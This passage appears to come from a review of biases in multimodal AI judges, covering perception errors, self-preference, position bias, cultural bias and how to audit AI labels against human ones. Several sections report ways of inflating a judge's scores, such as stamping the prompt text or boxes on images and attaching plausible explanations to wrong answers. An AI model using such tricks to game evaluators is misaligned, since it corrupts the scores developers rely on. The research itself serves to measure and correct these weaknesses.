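The judges could abstain whenever the evidence was missing, but they still gave high scores to many answers in those cases, which answers much of the objection. Missing-input scores fell, but this doesn't mean that the option to abstain made the judges worse. Abstaining is the right response to a black image, and the score leaves out those cases, so it excludes some of the judges' best decisions. The test also didn't include GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between them would remain if they could abstain.

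Lee and colleagues also tested five of the models for two errors known from text-only judging. Reversing the order of two answers changed some verdicts (position bias). Padding an answer without changing its meaning affected the verdicts more than reordering did.

### Perceptual judgment bias

The park-bench case raises the question of why a judge accepts a false claim about an image. It may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly and still gone along with the answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separate the two. They define perceptual judgment bias as a judge's failure to penalise an answer whose claims contradict the image. In symbols, an error occurs when

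$$s(x, r_{\text{false}}) \ge s(x, r_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $s$ is the judge's score, $x$ is the question with its image, and $r_{\text{false}}$ is an answer that describes the image wrongly. A tie counts as an error, because the false description has cost the answer nothing.

The first cause of error is insufficient perception. The judge counts three cups where there are four, so an answer that mentions three appears correct. The second is response anchoring. The judge counts four cups when asked directly, but when it grades an answer that mentions three, it uses the answer's count instead of its own.

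To measure how common each cause is, Park and colleagues altered correct answers to include a visual error while keeping the reasoning the same. They asked judges to compare the original and altered versions, and also asked each judge the visual question directly. They attributed a wrong verdict to insufficient perception if the judge also answered the direct question incorrectly, and to response anchoring if it answered correctly.

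| Judge | Insufficient perception | Response anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

Over half of each judge's errors came from anchoring. The direct question is an imperfect test of what a judge sees, since a model can guess correctly, and both judges are small by current standards. A model with better vision should make fewer perception errors, but reducing anchoring calls for a judge that uses what it already sees. Park and colleagues trained Perception-Judge to see better and to use what it sees.

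They also found that judges were better at rejecting an answer when both its reasoning and its description of the image were faulty. Accuracy on such answers was above 80%, but it fell by more than 10 points when the only error was visual. A labelled batch full of answers with several faults would therefore overstate how well a judge detects visual errors.

### Planted errors and plausible explanations

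Newer and larger judges still overlook visual errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good answers to 600 questions about images, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador, and human reviewers checked each edit. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. When they scored one answer at a time, the error left the score unchanged in 25–48% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt. They did best when prompted to score named aspects separately. When they compared the original and altered answers side by side, they failed to choose the original in 12–23% of cases.

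Khan and colleagues conclude that comparison is the more reliable method, but their control cases complicate that conclusion. Some edits, such as paraphrases, turned out to be harmless, and a good judge should have treated the two answers as equal. In side-by-side comparisons, harmless edits left the judges' verdicts unaffected in only 12–23% of cases, the same range as for real errors. Scores for single answers stayed the same in 26–50% of harmless cases, again close to the figures for real errors. A judge that picks the original answer may therefore have found the mistake or may just prefer the original wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the original answers and the planted errors, so its results as a judge should also be read with some caution.

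An explanation can make a false answer harder to reject. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges 180 answers (96 wrong and 84 right) to questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. The judges saw each answer alone and then with a short explanation supporting it.

| | Without explanation | With a plain explanation |
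|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but on average didn't change how well they told the two apart. Out of 180 answers, the average judge accepted about 12 more wrong ones and 9 more right ones. Those changes nearly cancel, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

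Text swayed judges mainly when it supported the particular answer, and deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain explanations. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led them to accept it in 36–39% of cases, compared with 10% for generic filler. The effect also appeared on easy questions, which judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions, but only 77% when a persuasive explanation came with them. This looks like response anchoring, because the judges could usually see the right answer.

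Contrary to the general pattern, two judges rejected more wrong answers when given a plain explanation than when given none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Each judge saw 96 wrong answers, so Gemini's rise amounts to about six answers and is safer to read as no effect than as an improvement. Luna did become more accepting on a second dataset, which tested whether judges could locate objects. GPT-5.4 followed the general pattern, and its rejection rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1%.

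Cai and colleagues also tested 11 of the judges with blank images. The judges became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation type. So the judges were using the images, but the explanations still swayed them.

### Self-preference in caption judging

GPT-5.4 mini wrote all 180 answers in that experiment, and it was also one of the 14 judges. Without explanations, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any judge. That fits self-preference, but one result doesn't prove it, since GPT-5.4 mini also readily accepted right answers and may be lenient no matter which model wrote the answer.

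Caption quality causes a similar problem, because a model that gives its own captions the highest scores might be biased toward them or might write the best ones. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) separates the two explanations by having every model judge every other. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. All twelve then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores.

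Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to captions by writer $i$. Koyama and colleagues adjust it in two steps:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \text{mean}_j}{\text{sd}_j}, \qquad \tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij} - \text{mean}_i}{\text{sd}_i}.$$

The first step compares each score with the average and spread of that judge's scores, which removes differences in strictness. The second compares the result with what all the judges gave the same writer, which removes differences in caption quality. Suppose a model writes unusually good captions, and the other eleven judges rate them 1.5 standard deviations above their own averages. If the model also rates them at 1.5, its score for itself is zero after the second step. If it rates them higher, at 2, that score is positive.

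All twelve models had positive self-preference scores, both with and without reference captions. If each sign were an independent coin toss, the chance of twelve positives would be about 1 in 4,000. Without reference captions, the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84. Reference captions reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others.

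These scores show how unusual a model's rating of its own captions is, but not how many points it adds to them. If the other eleven judges agree closely, even slight favouritism produces a large score. A single outlier can also distort the results. With reference captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest score, 0.49, largely because LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions exceptionally low, which widened the spread. Without LLaVA-1.5, the score was 0.93.

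One likely cause of self-preference is familiarity. A model writes text to which it assigns high probability, and earlier studies found that text-only judges overrate such text. Self-preference could also come from the insufficient perception that Park and colleagues describe, because a model that misreads an image when writing a caption will probably misread it again when judging. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Gemini gave the caption full marks, while most judges gave it less than their usual score for Gemini's captions or for captions in general.

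Favouritism also extended to related models. Four of the models build on Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba. These four tended to favour one another, with positive scores in 9 of the 12 pairings of one as judge and another as writer. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. LLaVA-NeXT reuses a component and training data from LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model.

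The study covers only short captions and models that are now old, so current judges may not show preferences of the same size. But it shows why choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid self-preference. Molmo builds on a Qwen model, even though it has a different developer. Combining several judges, as Koyama and colleagues do in their Pomms ensemble, reduces the effect of any one model's preferences, though less so if the judges are related. Those relationships can be hard to trace. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, and the researchers couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data.

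## Typical errors when an AI judges generated images

An AI judge compares generated images using only the images and the prompt, and there is often no objectively correct choice. Researchers look for errors in two main ways. They change an image in a way that shouldn't affect its score and check whether the score changes, or they compare the judge's choices with people's and look for patterns in the disagreements.

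### Edits that raise scores

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether superficial edits could raise an image's score. They built a benchmark called FRAME from 500 images, 100 each of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. For each image, GPT-4o wrote an instruction from randomly chosen elements, such as three flamingos drinking in a meadow. The researchers often changed some elements, for instance to four flamingos in a rainforest, before DALL-E 3 generated the image. The more elements they changed, the worse the image was likely to fit the original instruction. Human annotators scored the fit from 1 to 5, averaging 2.57.

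Eight judges then scored the pictures from 0 to 5, with and without edits. The researchers adjusted brightness or gamma (which mainly shifts the midtones), added a black border, drew boxes around objects, or stamped text on the picture. None of these edits makes a picture fit its instruction better. The table gives the average change in points for five of the judges, calculated from the published averages for each type of image.

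| Edit | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Gamma | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Black border | +0.08 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| The words "Reference Image" | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.28 |
| One keyword from the instruction | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
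| The whole instruction | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.27 | +0.21 | +0.82 |
| Boxes around objects | +0.17 | +0.52 | +0.47 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

Stamping the whole instruction on the picture raised the average score from all eight judges on every type of image, although most people would probably see the text as a flaw. Boxes had an even larger effect on GPT-4o, whose average score for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05. Changing the brightness or gamma had much less effect.

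These figures are worst cases, because Hwang and colleagues tried 16 strengths of brightness and gamma, seven border widths and five text positions, and reported the most effective setting for each judge and type of image. The best of 16 settings will usually show a small rise by chance, so the smallest increases may not reflect any real preference. The best settings also included both darker and brighter images, so the results don't establish a general preference for bright ones. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored pictures of people highest when they were slightly darker than the originals, and pictures of animals highest when they were much brighter.

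There were 34 combinations of edit and image type, including a beauty filter for pictures of people. Scores rose in 22 combinations (64.71%) for GPT-4o-mini and 23 (67.65%) for GPT-4o, a difference too small to show that the smaller model is more robust. In the GPT-4.1 family, the published averages rose in 26 combinations for the full model and 30 for the mini version, but adding boxes noticeably raised only the full model's scores. A larger model may therefore resist one edit better than a smaller model does and another worse.

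People scored only the unedited pictures, and the judges were prompted to assess quality as well as relevance. A judge that scores a dim picture a few hundredths of a point higher after brightening may therefore be matching human preferences. The higher scores for pictures with stamped text or boxes are much harder to justify.

Superficial edits also swayed the judge when it compared images side by side. Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare each image in one set with an image in a second set made from the same prompt, showing each pair in both orders. For four of the five image types, the first set won no more often than the second before it was edited, but won more often afterwards. Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes barely helped when it scored single images. A black border still raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by about 10%.

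### How separate qualities become one verdict

An AI judge can also err by weighting the qualities of an image differently than people do. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators. For each pair, one person gave an overall rating and separate ratings for aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy, visual artifacts and whether the requested objects were present. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models rated the same pairs.

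People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every quality except the presence of the requested objects. Claude's overall ratings were closely tied to whether those objects were present, while people's were tied more closely to style and artifacts. Claude and GPT-4o both emphasized aesthetics, as people did, but GPT-4o's ratings of the separate qualities were only weakly correlated with one another.

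Suppose image A contains everything in the prompt but shows a person with a twisted arm, while image B leaves out a minor object and has no visible defects. A judge that puts a lot of weight on whether the requested objects are present would tend to pick A, though most people might pick B. If the judge does this consistently, a reward model trained on its labels learns to prefer images that include every requested object, even when they show deformed bodies.

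However, correlations don't measure those weights directly. If the two images in most pairs showed the requested objects equally well, that quality would correlate only weakly with the overall rating, even if people cared about it a great deal. People may also give an image they like higher marks for everything, which would strengthen the correlations between their ratings. GPT-4o's weaker correlations could mean that it judged each quality more independently than people did.

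The judges were much worse at assessing some qualities than others. The correlation between GPT-4o's judgments and people's was 0.50 for objects but only 0.34 for style and 0.35 for artifacts, where 1 would be perfect. Parthasarathy and colleagues then built simpler tests with one image and one yes-or-no question, on which random guessing would score 50%.

| Question | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
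|---|---|---|---|
| Is this body anatomically possible? | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| Are the objects in the stated positions? | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Does the image have the stated style? | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% |

The anatomy test used computer-drawn bodies, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways. The models often labelled vigorous but normal poses impossible, such as a person kicking a football or a runner seen from below. Labels from a judge with this fault would underrate good pictures of athletes and dancers and favour pictures of people standing still. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, the models gave reasonable estimates, but their verdicts were no better. They apparently failed at working out whether a body could bend that way.

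Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The drawn bodies also look unlike most generated images, so the scores don't show how often a judge would make this mistake on a real batch.

### Coherence against photorealism

Style was one of the qualities people and models disagreed on most. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared labels from the open model Qwen2.5-VL with human choices in Pick-a-Pic v2, a collection of preferences from users of a public image-generation website. Qwen2.5-VL tended to favour images that made sense as a whole and kept a consistent style. It often gave too little weight to prompt terms such as "8k" and "hyper-detailed", which ask for a photorealistic look. People cared more about photorealism, even when an image missed some details of the requested style.

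The evidence for this pattern is a set of examples, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on about 83% of the pairs in a 5,000-pair sample, and random errors and other preferences account for some of the remaining 17% or so. The researchers had used PickScore to filter out many ambiguous pairs, so the sample was easier than the full collection.

Pham and colleagues distinguish two gaps that can produce such a disagreement. In a model–human gap, the judge's preferences differ from people's. In a human–prompt gap, people prefer something other than what the prompt requests. Both gaps can appear in the same pair of images.

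For the prompt "watercolour of a lighthouse, hyper-detailed, 8k", suppose image A is a loose watercolour with few details and image B looks like a sharp photograph. An AI judge picks A, ignoring "hyper-detailed, 8k", while most people pick B, ignoring "watercolour". If the prompt were only "watercolour of a lighthouse", only the judge's choice would follow it.

People who choose an image that doesn't match the prompt may not have made a mistake. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts and then chose between the results, so they knew more about what they wanted than their prompts conveyed. Someone may type a style term out of habit and be happy with a picture that lacks that style. But these users are self-selected enthusiasts, and other people may not share their taste for photorealism.

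Whether to call the judge biased therefore depends on the purpose of the labels. A developer who wants to predict which image users will choose should treat the preference for A as an error in both versions of the example. A developer who wants a generator that follows instructions should not correct the judge towards B in the second version, since that would teach the generator to ignore the word "watercolour". Asking people separately which image they prefer and which one follows the prompt better would show which gap exists. Pham and colleagues aim to close only the model–human gap, and their method, DeDPO, does so with a small set of human labels.

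### Professional designers and position bias

Ordinary users' choices are a poor guide to the quality of some images, such as posters and logos, where professionals apply stricter standards to typography and layout. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences from ten professional designers in two groups of five. One group judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other judged overall preference, colour accuracy, spatial accuracy and whether the requested text appeared correctly. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. Four recent generators each made one image per prompt, giving six pairs per prompt, 480 per criterion and 4,320 in all.

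Of the six open multimodal models and three dedicated scorers tested, the best was HPSv2.1, a reward model trained on human choices. It agreed with the majority of designers on 54.3% of pairs, where random guessing would get 50%. The multimodal models ranged from 50.9% to 53.9%.

Part of the problem is that the designers disagreed with one another. All five chose the same image in 17.3% of pairs, four out of five did in 36.1%, and the remaining 46.6% split three to two. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a single designer matches the majority 74.1% of the time:

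$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 = 0.741.$$

This figure is too generous as a human benchmark, because each designer's own vote helps to form the majority. Five people voting at random would reach about 69% on the same measure. Comparing each designer with the other four, and counting a two–two tie as half a match, changes the last term:

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 \approx 0.60.$$

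Two randomly chosen designers agreed on only about 58% of pairs. The automatic systems still did worse than a designer would, but by closer to 6 points than 20.

Some of the dedicated scorers did worse than chance on particular criteria. LAION-Aesthetic-V2, which rates how attractive an image is without using the prompt, matched the designers on only 41.1% of pairs on whether the requested text appeared correctly. Random guessing would match about 50%, so it tended to favor the images that designers rejected. It may have given high scores to the visual style of a generator that rendered text badly.

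Zhu and colleagues showed every pair to the multimodal models in both orders. If a model chose the image on the left both times, or the one on the right both times, position had decided the verdict. They counted these cases as half right. With $b$ for the share of pairs decided by position and $c$ for accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy is roughly

$$0.5\,b + (1-b)\,c.$$

| Judge | Decided by position ($b$) | Accuracy on the rest ($c$) | Overall accuracy |
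|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 86.8% | 65.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.9% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.9% | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The models with the most position bias were usually the most accurate when their verdicts stayed the same in both orders. The two effects nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy hardly varied between models. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the largest model was much less affected by order than the smallest, but was barely more accurate overall.

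The models with strong position bias don't necessarily perceive content better, although Zhu and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between position bias and perception. Suppose a judge picks the left-hand image unless the right-hand one is obviously better. It will give the same verdict after the images are swapped only on easy pairs, so its accuracy on those pairs will be high. A judge with equal perception but weaker bias will also give consistent verdicts on harder pairs, and will get more of them wrong. Kimi-VL's accuracy of 65.6% is based on the roughly 13% of pairs where it was consistent, while Gemma's 54.6% is based on 56% of pairs, and easy pairs probably make up a larger share of Kimi-VL's set.

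A developer who shows each pair in both orders and keeps only the consistent verdicts will therefore get cleaner labels, but fewer of them, and mostly for pairs with an obvious difference. Position bias was also worst on abstract criteria such as colour harmony and visual hierarchy, so this filtering would remove more of the labels for those criteria.

The experiment tested only open models, so leading commercial judges may do better. A small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1% accuracy on held-out pairs, so the images did contain patterns a model could learn.

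### AI-made images against photographs

An AI judge might also prefer images that another AI made. Early evidence came from image search, where a model ranks pictures by how well they match a written query. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) merged several human-written captions of each photograph into one prompt, used Stable Diffusion XL to generate several pictures from it, and kept the one most similar to the photograph. In a human check on one of the paper's two collections, people found the photograph more relevant to the query in 46% of cases, the AI-made picture more relevant in 14%, and the two equally relevant in the rest.

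Many of the search models still ranked the AI-made pictures higher, but the size of the effect varied widely. The figures below are the share of queries for which each model ranked the matching picture first when the same collection contained both versions.

| Search model | Photograph first | AI-made picture first |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

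The study's design may have favored the AI-made pictures. They were generated from the same captions that served as queries, so they probably showed little beyond what the captions mentioned, while photographs contain many details that their captions leave out. The human check makes it unlikely that the AI-made pictures were more relevant, but they could still be easier for a search model to match. In the experiments, the preference also grew when more of a search model's training photographs were replaced with AI-made pictures.

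These search models predate the current multimodal judges, and more recent work bears on judges only indirectly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on real photographs and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and found that the leading models now recognise AI-made faces better than young adults do. A judge that can tell the two apart could favour AI-made images or mark them down, and its ability to recognise them doesn't show which.

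*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that language models shared a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Koyama and colleagues, by contrast, found self-preference in caption judging. If image judges share a preference for AI-made images, replacing one company's model with another's won't remove it.

In many preference datasets, both images in a pair come from AI generators, so a judge's general preference for AI-made images would cancel out. It would matter in collections that include photographs, such as the HPD v2 test set, or when a developer compares an edited photograph with the original. It could also affect an ordinary pair if one generator's images look more AI-made than the other's.

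### Cultural and demographic bias

A judge can also favour images that show familiar customs or particular groups of people. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that vision-language models interpreted Western images better than East Asian ones and added biased associations when completing neutral image descriptions, particularly of women and minorities. These findings concern the models in general, but a judge built on one could easily carry the same faults into its labels.

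Suppose an AI judge compares two images generated for the prompt "a bride on her wedding day", one showing a bride in a white dress and the other a Chinese bride in traditional red. A judge that doesn't recognise the red outfit as wedding clothes might mark the second image down for not following the prompt. Its explanation would mention only prompt-following, so a developer reading explanations one at a time could miss the cultural pattern. *CulturalFrames* (2025) tests both image generators and evaluation metrics against cultural expectations, which should reveal errors of this kind.

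Hwang and colleagues applied a beauty filter to pictures of people, which raised the average score from four judges and lowered it from the other four. The largest rise was 3.8% and the largest fall was 8.3%. These results show no common direction, although the researchers warn that judges may reinforce conventional standards of beauty. The test offers limited evidence of how judges respond to faces because the results average over everyone pictured, which could hide a rise in one group's scores and a fall in another's.

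A more direct test would use pairs that differ only in the apparent ethnicity, age or sex of the person shown, with a prompt that specifies none of these. If a judge chose one group much more than half the time across many such pairs, its labels would favour that group. Human labels and the reward models trained on them need the same test. The *TASTE* designers worked in eight countries, but all came from one platform and judged English-language prompts, so agreement with them wouldn't show that a judge is fair to other cultures.

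## Checking a batch of AI labels against people before training

Bias varies with the judge, the prompt and the kind of image, so published figures can't tell a developer how biased a particular batch of labels is. The developer has to compare some of the labels with people's. An audit can go as follows:

1. Draw pairs at random from the finished batch, after any filtering, because filters change which pairs remain.
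2. Have at least two people label each pair, with the images in random order and the AI label hidden.
3. Calculate how often the judge agrees with a person, and compare that with how often two people agree.
4. Sort the disagreements by features that might explain them, such as saturation, style or the generator that made each image.
5. Run the judge again on the same pairs with the images swapped.
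6. Edit one feature of an image, leave everything else alone, and check whether the label changes.

The rate at which two people agree with each other serves as the ceiling for an AI judge, and the judge's own rate of agreement with people means little without it. In *AVENUE* (2026), a benchmark for audio and video editing, the main AI judge agreed with people on only 67.0% of pairs, but people agreed with one another on only 71.1%.

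The two figures also have to cover the same kind of pairs. For *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two annotators compared 350 pairs of images made by language models and agreed on 70.6%. One AI judge matched individual annotators 74.8% of the time. The same judge's agreement rose to 82.4% when the comparison left out ambiguous pairs and kept only the 74 where the annotators agreed and the judge also preferred one image.

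Swapping the images shows how many labels depend on position. If the developer randomised the order during labelling, position bias mostly adds random error. If one generator's images always appeared on the left, position bias systematically skews the labels for or against that generator.

The editing step tests whether a feature causes the judge's choice. Sorting disagreements can't show this, because saturated images, for example, might also be sharper or come from a newer generator. People should see the edited pairs too, since an edit may also change their choices.

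In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), AI judges chose between a model's critique of a photograph and a person's. Cutting the model's critiques from 50–150 words to 30–60 reduced the judges' preference for them by 18.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 12.4 for GPT-5.5, 7.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shorter critiques probably contained less advice too, so length may not explain the whole drop.

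If the labels are scores, the audit should compare the full distribution of the AI's scores with that of people's scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which AI raters avoided the ends of the scale. Such a rater can match people's average score while rating the worst images too high and the best too low.

### A worked example with 400 pairs

Suppose an audit covers 400 pairs, each with an AI label and a label from one of its human annotators, picked at random. The judge agrees with the person on 75% of pairs, and two people agree on 76%, so the judge looks almost as good as a person. But it picks the more saturated image in 70% of pairs, while people pick it in 52%. Those figures determine the whole table:

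| | Person picks the more saturated image | Person picks the duller image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the more saturated image | 194 | 86 | 280 |
| Judge picks the duller image | 14 | 106 | 120 |
| Total | 208 | 192 | 400 |

The gap is 72 pairs, or 18 percentage points, and it comes entirely from the disagreements. With $b = 86$ and $c = 14$ for the two kinds of disagreement and $n = 400$, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

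$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.18 \pm 0.046.$$

The judge therefore favours saturation by somewhere between 13.4 and 22.6 points more than people do. The formula accounts for both sets of labels covering the same pairs. Treating them as separate samples would widen the interval to about 6.6 points either way.

Overall agreement hides the gap because it depends on the total number of disagreements, $b + c$, while the gap depends on the difference between the two directions, $b - c$. A judge with 50 disagreements in each direction would also agree with people 75% of the time but would have no gap. Two people from the same pool would disagree on 96 of these pairs, and those disagreements should split roughly 48 to 48. The judge's disagreements with people split 86 to 14. It matches people on 93% of the pairs where people chose the more saturated image and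 on only 55% of the others.

Random errors can also produce a gap without systematic bias, because they move any share towards 50%. If people choose the more saturated image in a share $p$ of pairs and a judge reverses a random share $e$ of their choices, the judge will choose it in about $p + e(1-2p)$ of pairs. Here that would be 51%, far below 70%. But when people choose the more saturated image 80% of the time, a judge with 20% random errors chooses it only 68% of the time, and that 12-point gap would not be evidence of a bias against saturation.

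Rarer features need many more labels. Suppose a visible hand distinguishes the two images in only 5% of pairs. A random sample of 400 would contain about 20 such pairs, and with the same rates of disagreement the margin of error would be about 20 points, too wide to detect an 18-point gap. For a margin of $w$, the number of relevant pairs needed is

$$m = \left(\frac{1.96}{w}\right)^2 (d - g^2),$$

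where $d$ is the share of disagreements and $g$ is the gap. A 10-point margin takes 84 relevant pairs, or about 1,700 random ones. If the feature appears in 1% of pairs, it takes about 8,400. A developer who can find the relevant pairs automatically can sample them directly, but must then weight them correctly when estimating overall agreement.

Listing the suspected features before looking at the results also helps, because out of 20 features with no real bias, one on average will fall outside its 95% interval by chance.

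Many audits also report a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall shares of each answer but chose independently. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is most useful when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), AI judges checked whether generated images expressed particular cultural values. On one value, the paper's less flexible method agreed with people on 88.3% of 120 judgements but had a kappa of only 0.20. Nearly all the agreement came from cases where neither found the value, and the method detected only 2 of the 16 cases that people had found. Kappa doesn't reveal the saturation bias, though. It is almost the same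 for the judge in the worked example (0.49) as for a judge with 50 disagreements in each direction (0.50).

### Why agreement between AI judges is weak evidence

A second AI judge is an unreliable substitute for human annotators because AI judges often make the same mistakes and so agree on wrong labels. Their agreement would be strong evidence that a label was right if their mistakes were independent.

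Lyu and colleagues compared AI judges with people on 60 pairs of generated images. Three AI judges and three people decided which image in each pair expressed a given cultural value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. The researchers counted an AI judge's verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the images. The AI judges agreed with one another 74% of the time and the people 54%, but the AI majority matched the human majority on only 38% of pairs.

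Most of that mismatch came from ties. The human majority rated 30 of the 60 pairs "about the same", while the AI majority rated only 5 that way. When people did prefer an image, the AI majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The judges' shared error was therefore mainly to pick one image when people rated the two about the same. The sample is small and the question unusual, but the result suggests that an audit should let people answer "about the same", even if the judge has to choose.

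The larger measurements come from text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, averaged 0.391, and the number of independent votes that $k$ such judges are worth is

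$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine judges' majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On a second task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the panel was again worth about two votes.

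Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth four to six votes on the same kind of task. That comparison favours people, because the human majority defines the right answer, so a mistake most people make can't count as an error.

Choosing judges from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even across companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of that overlap could come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

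Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why diversity may achieve so little. If two judges wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of those claims. That share would rise to 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families by one method, and to 8.2% with 0.26, the average across families. In their results, pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% by that method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

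They also looked for shared errors without human labels, by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. Two models that accept both statements must share an error. This caught 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, but it can't catch consistent mistakes. Swapping the order of two images has the same limitation, since a judge that always picks the more saturated image gives the same verdict either way.

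Newer judges still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a fast classifier called Jev with three current language models on 5,003 human-labelled judgements of text. When Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. On graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than with people. Both patterns could come from errors in the human labels or from an unwritten scoring convention that the raters followed. When several judges confidently contradict a human label, a developer should have new annotators check the item before concluding that the judges are wrong.

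AI judges can also share a bias towards a simple feature such as length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI ratings of an answer's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding more judges with the same tendency would make the ratings more stable without bringing them closer to people's.

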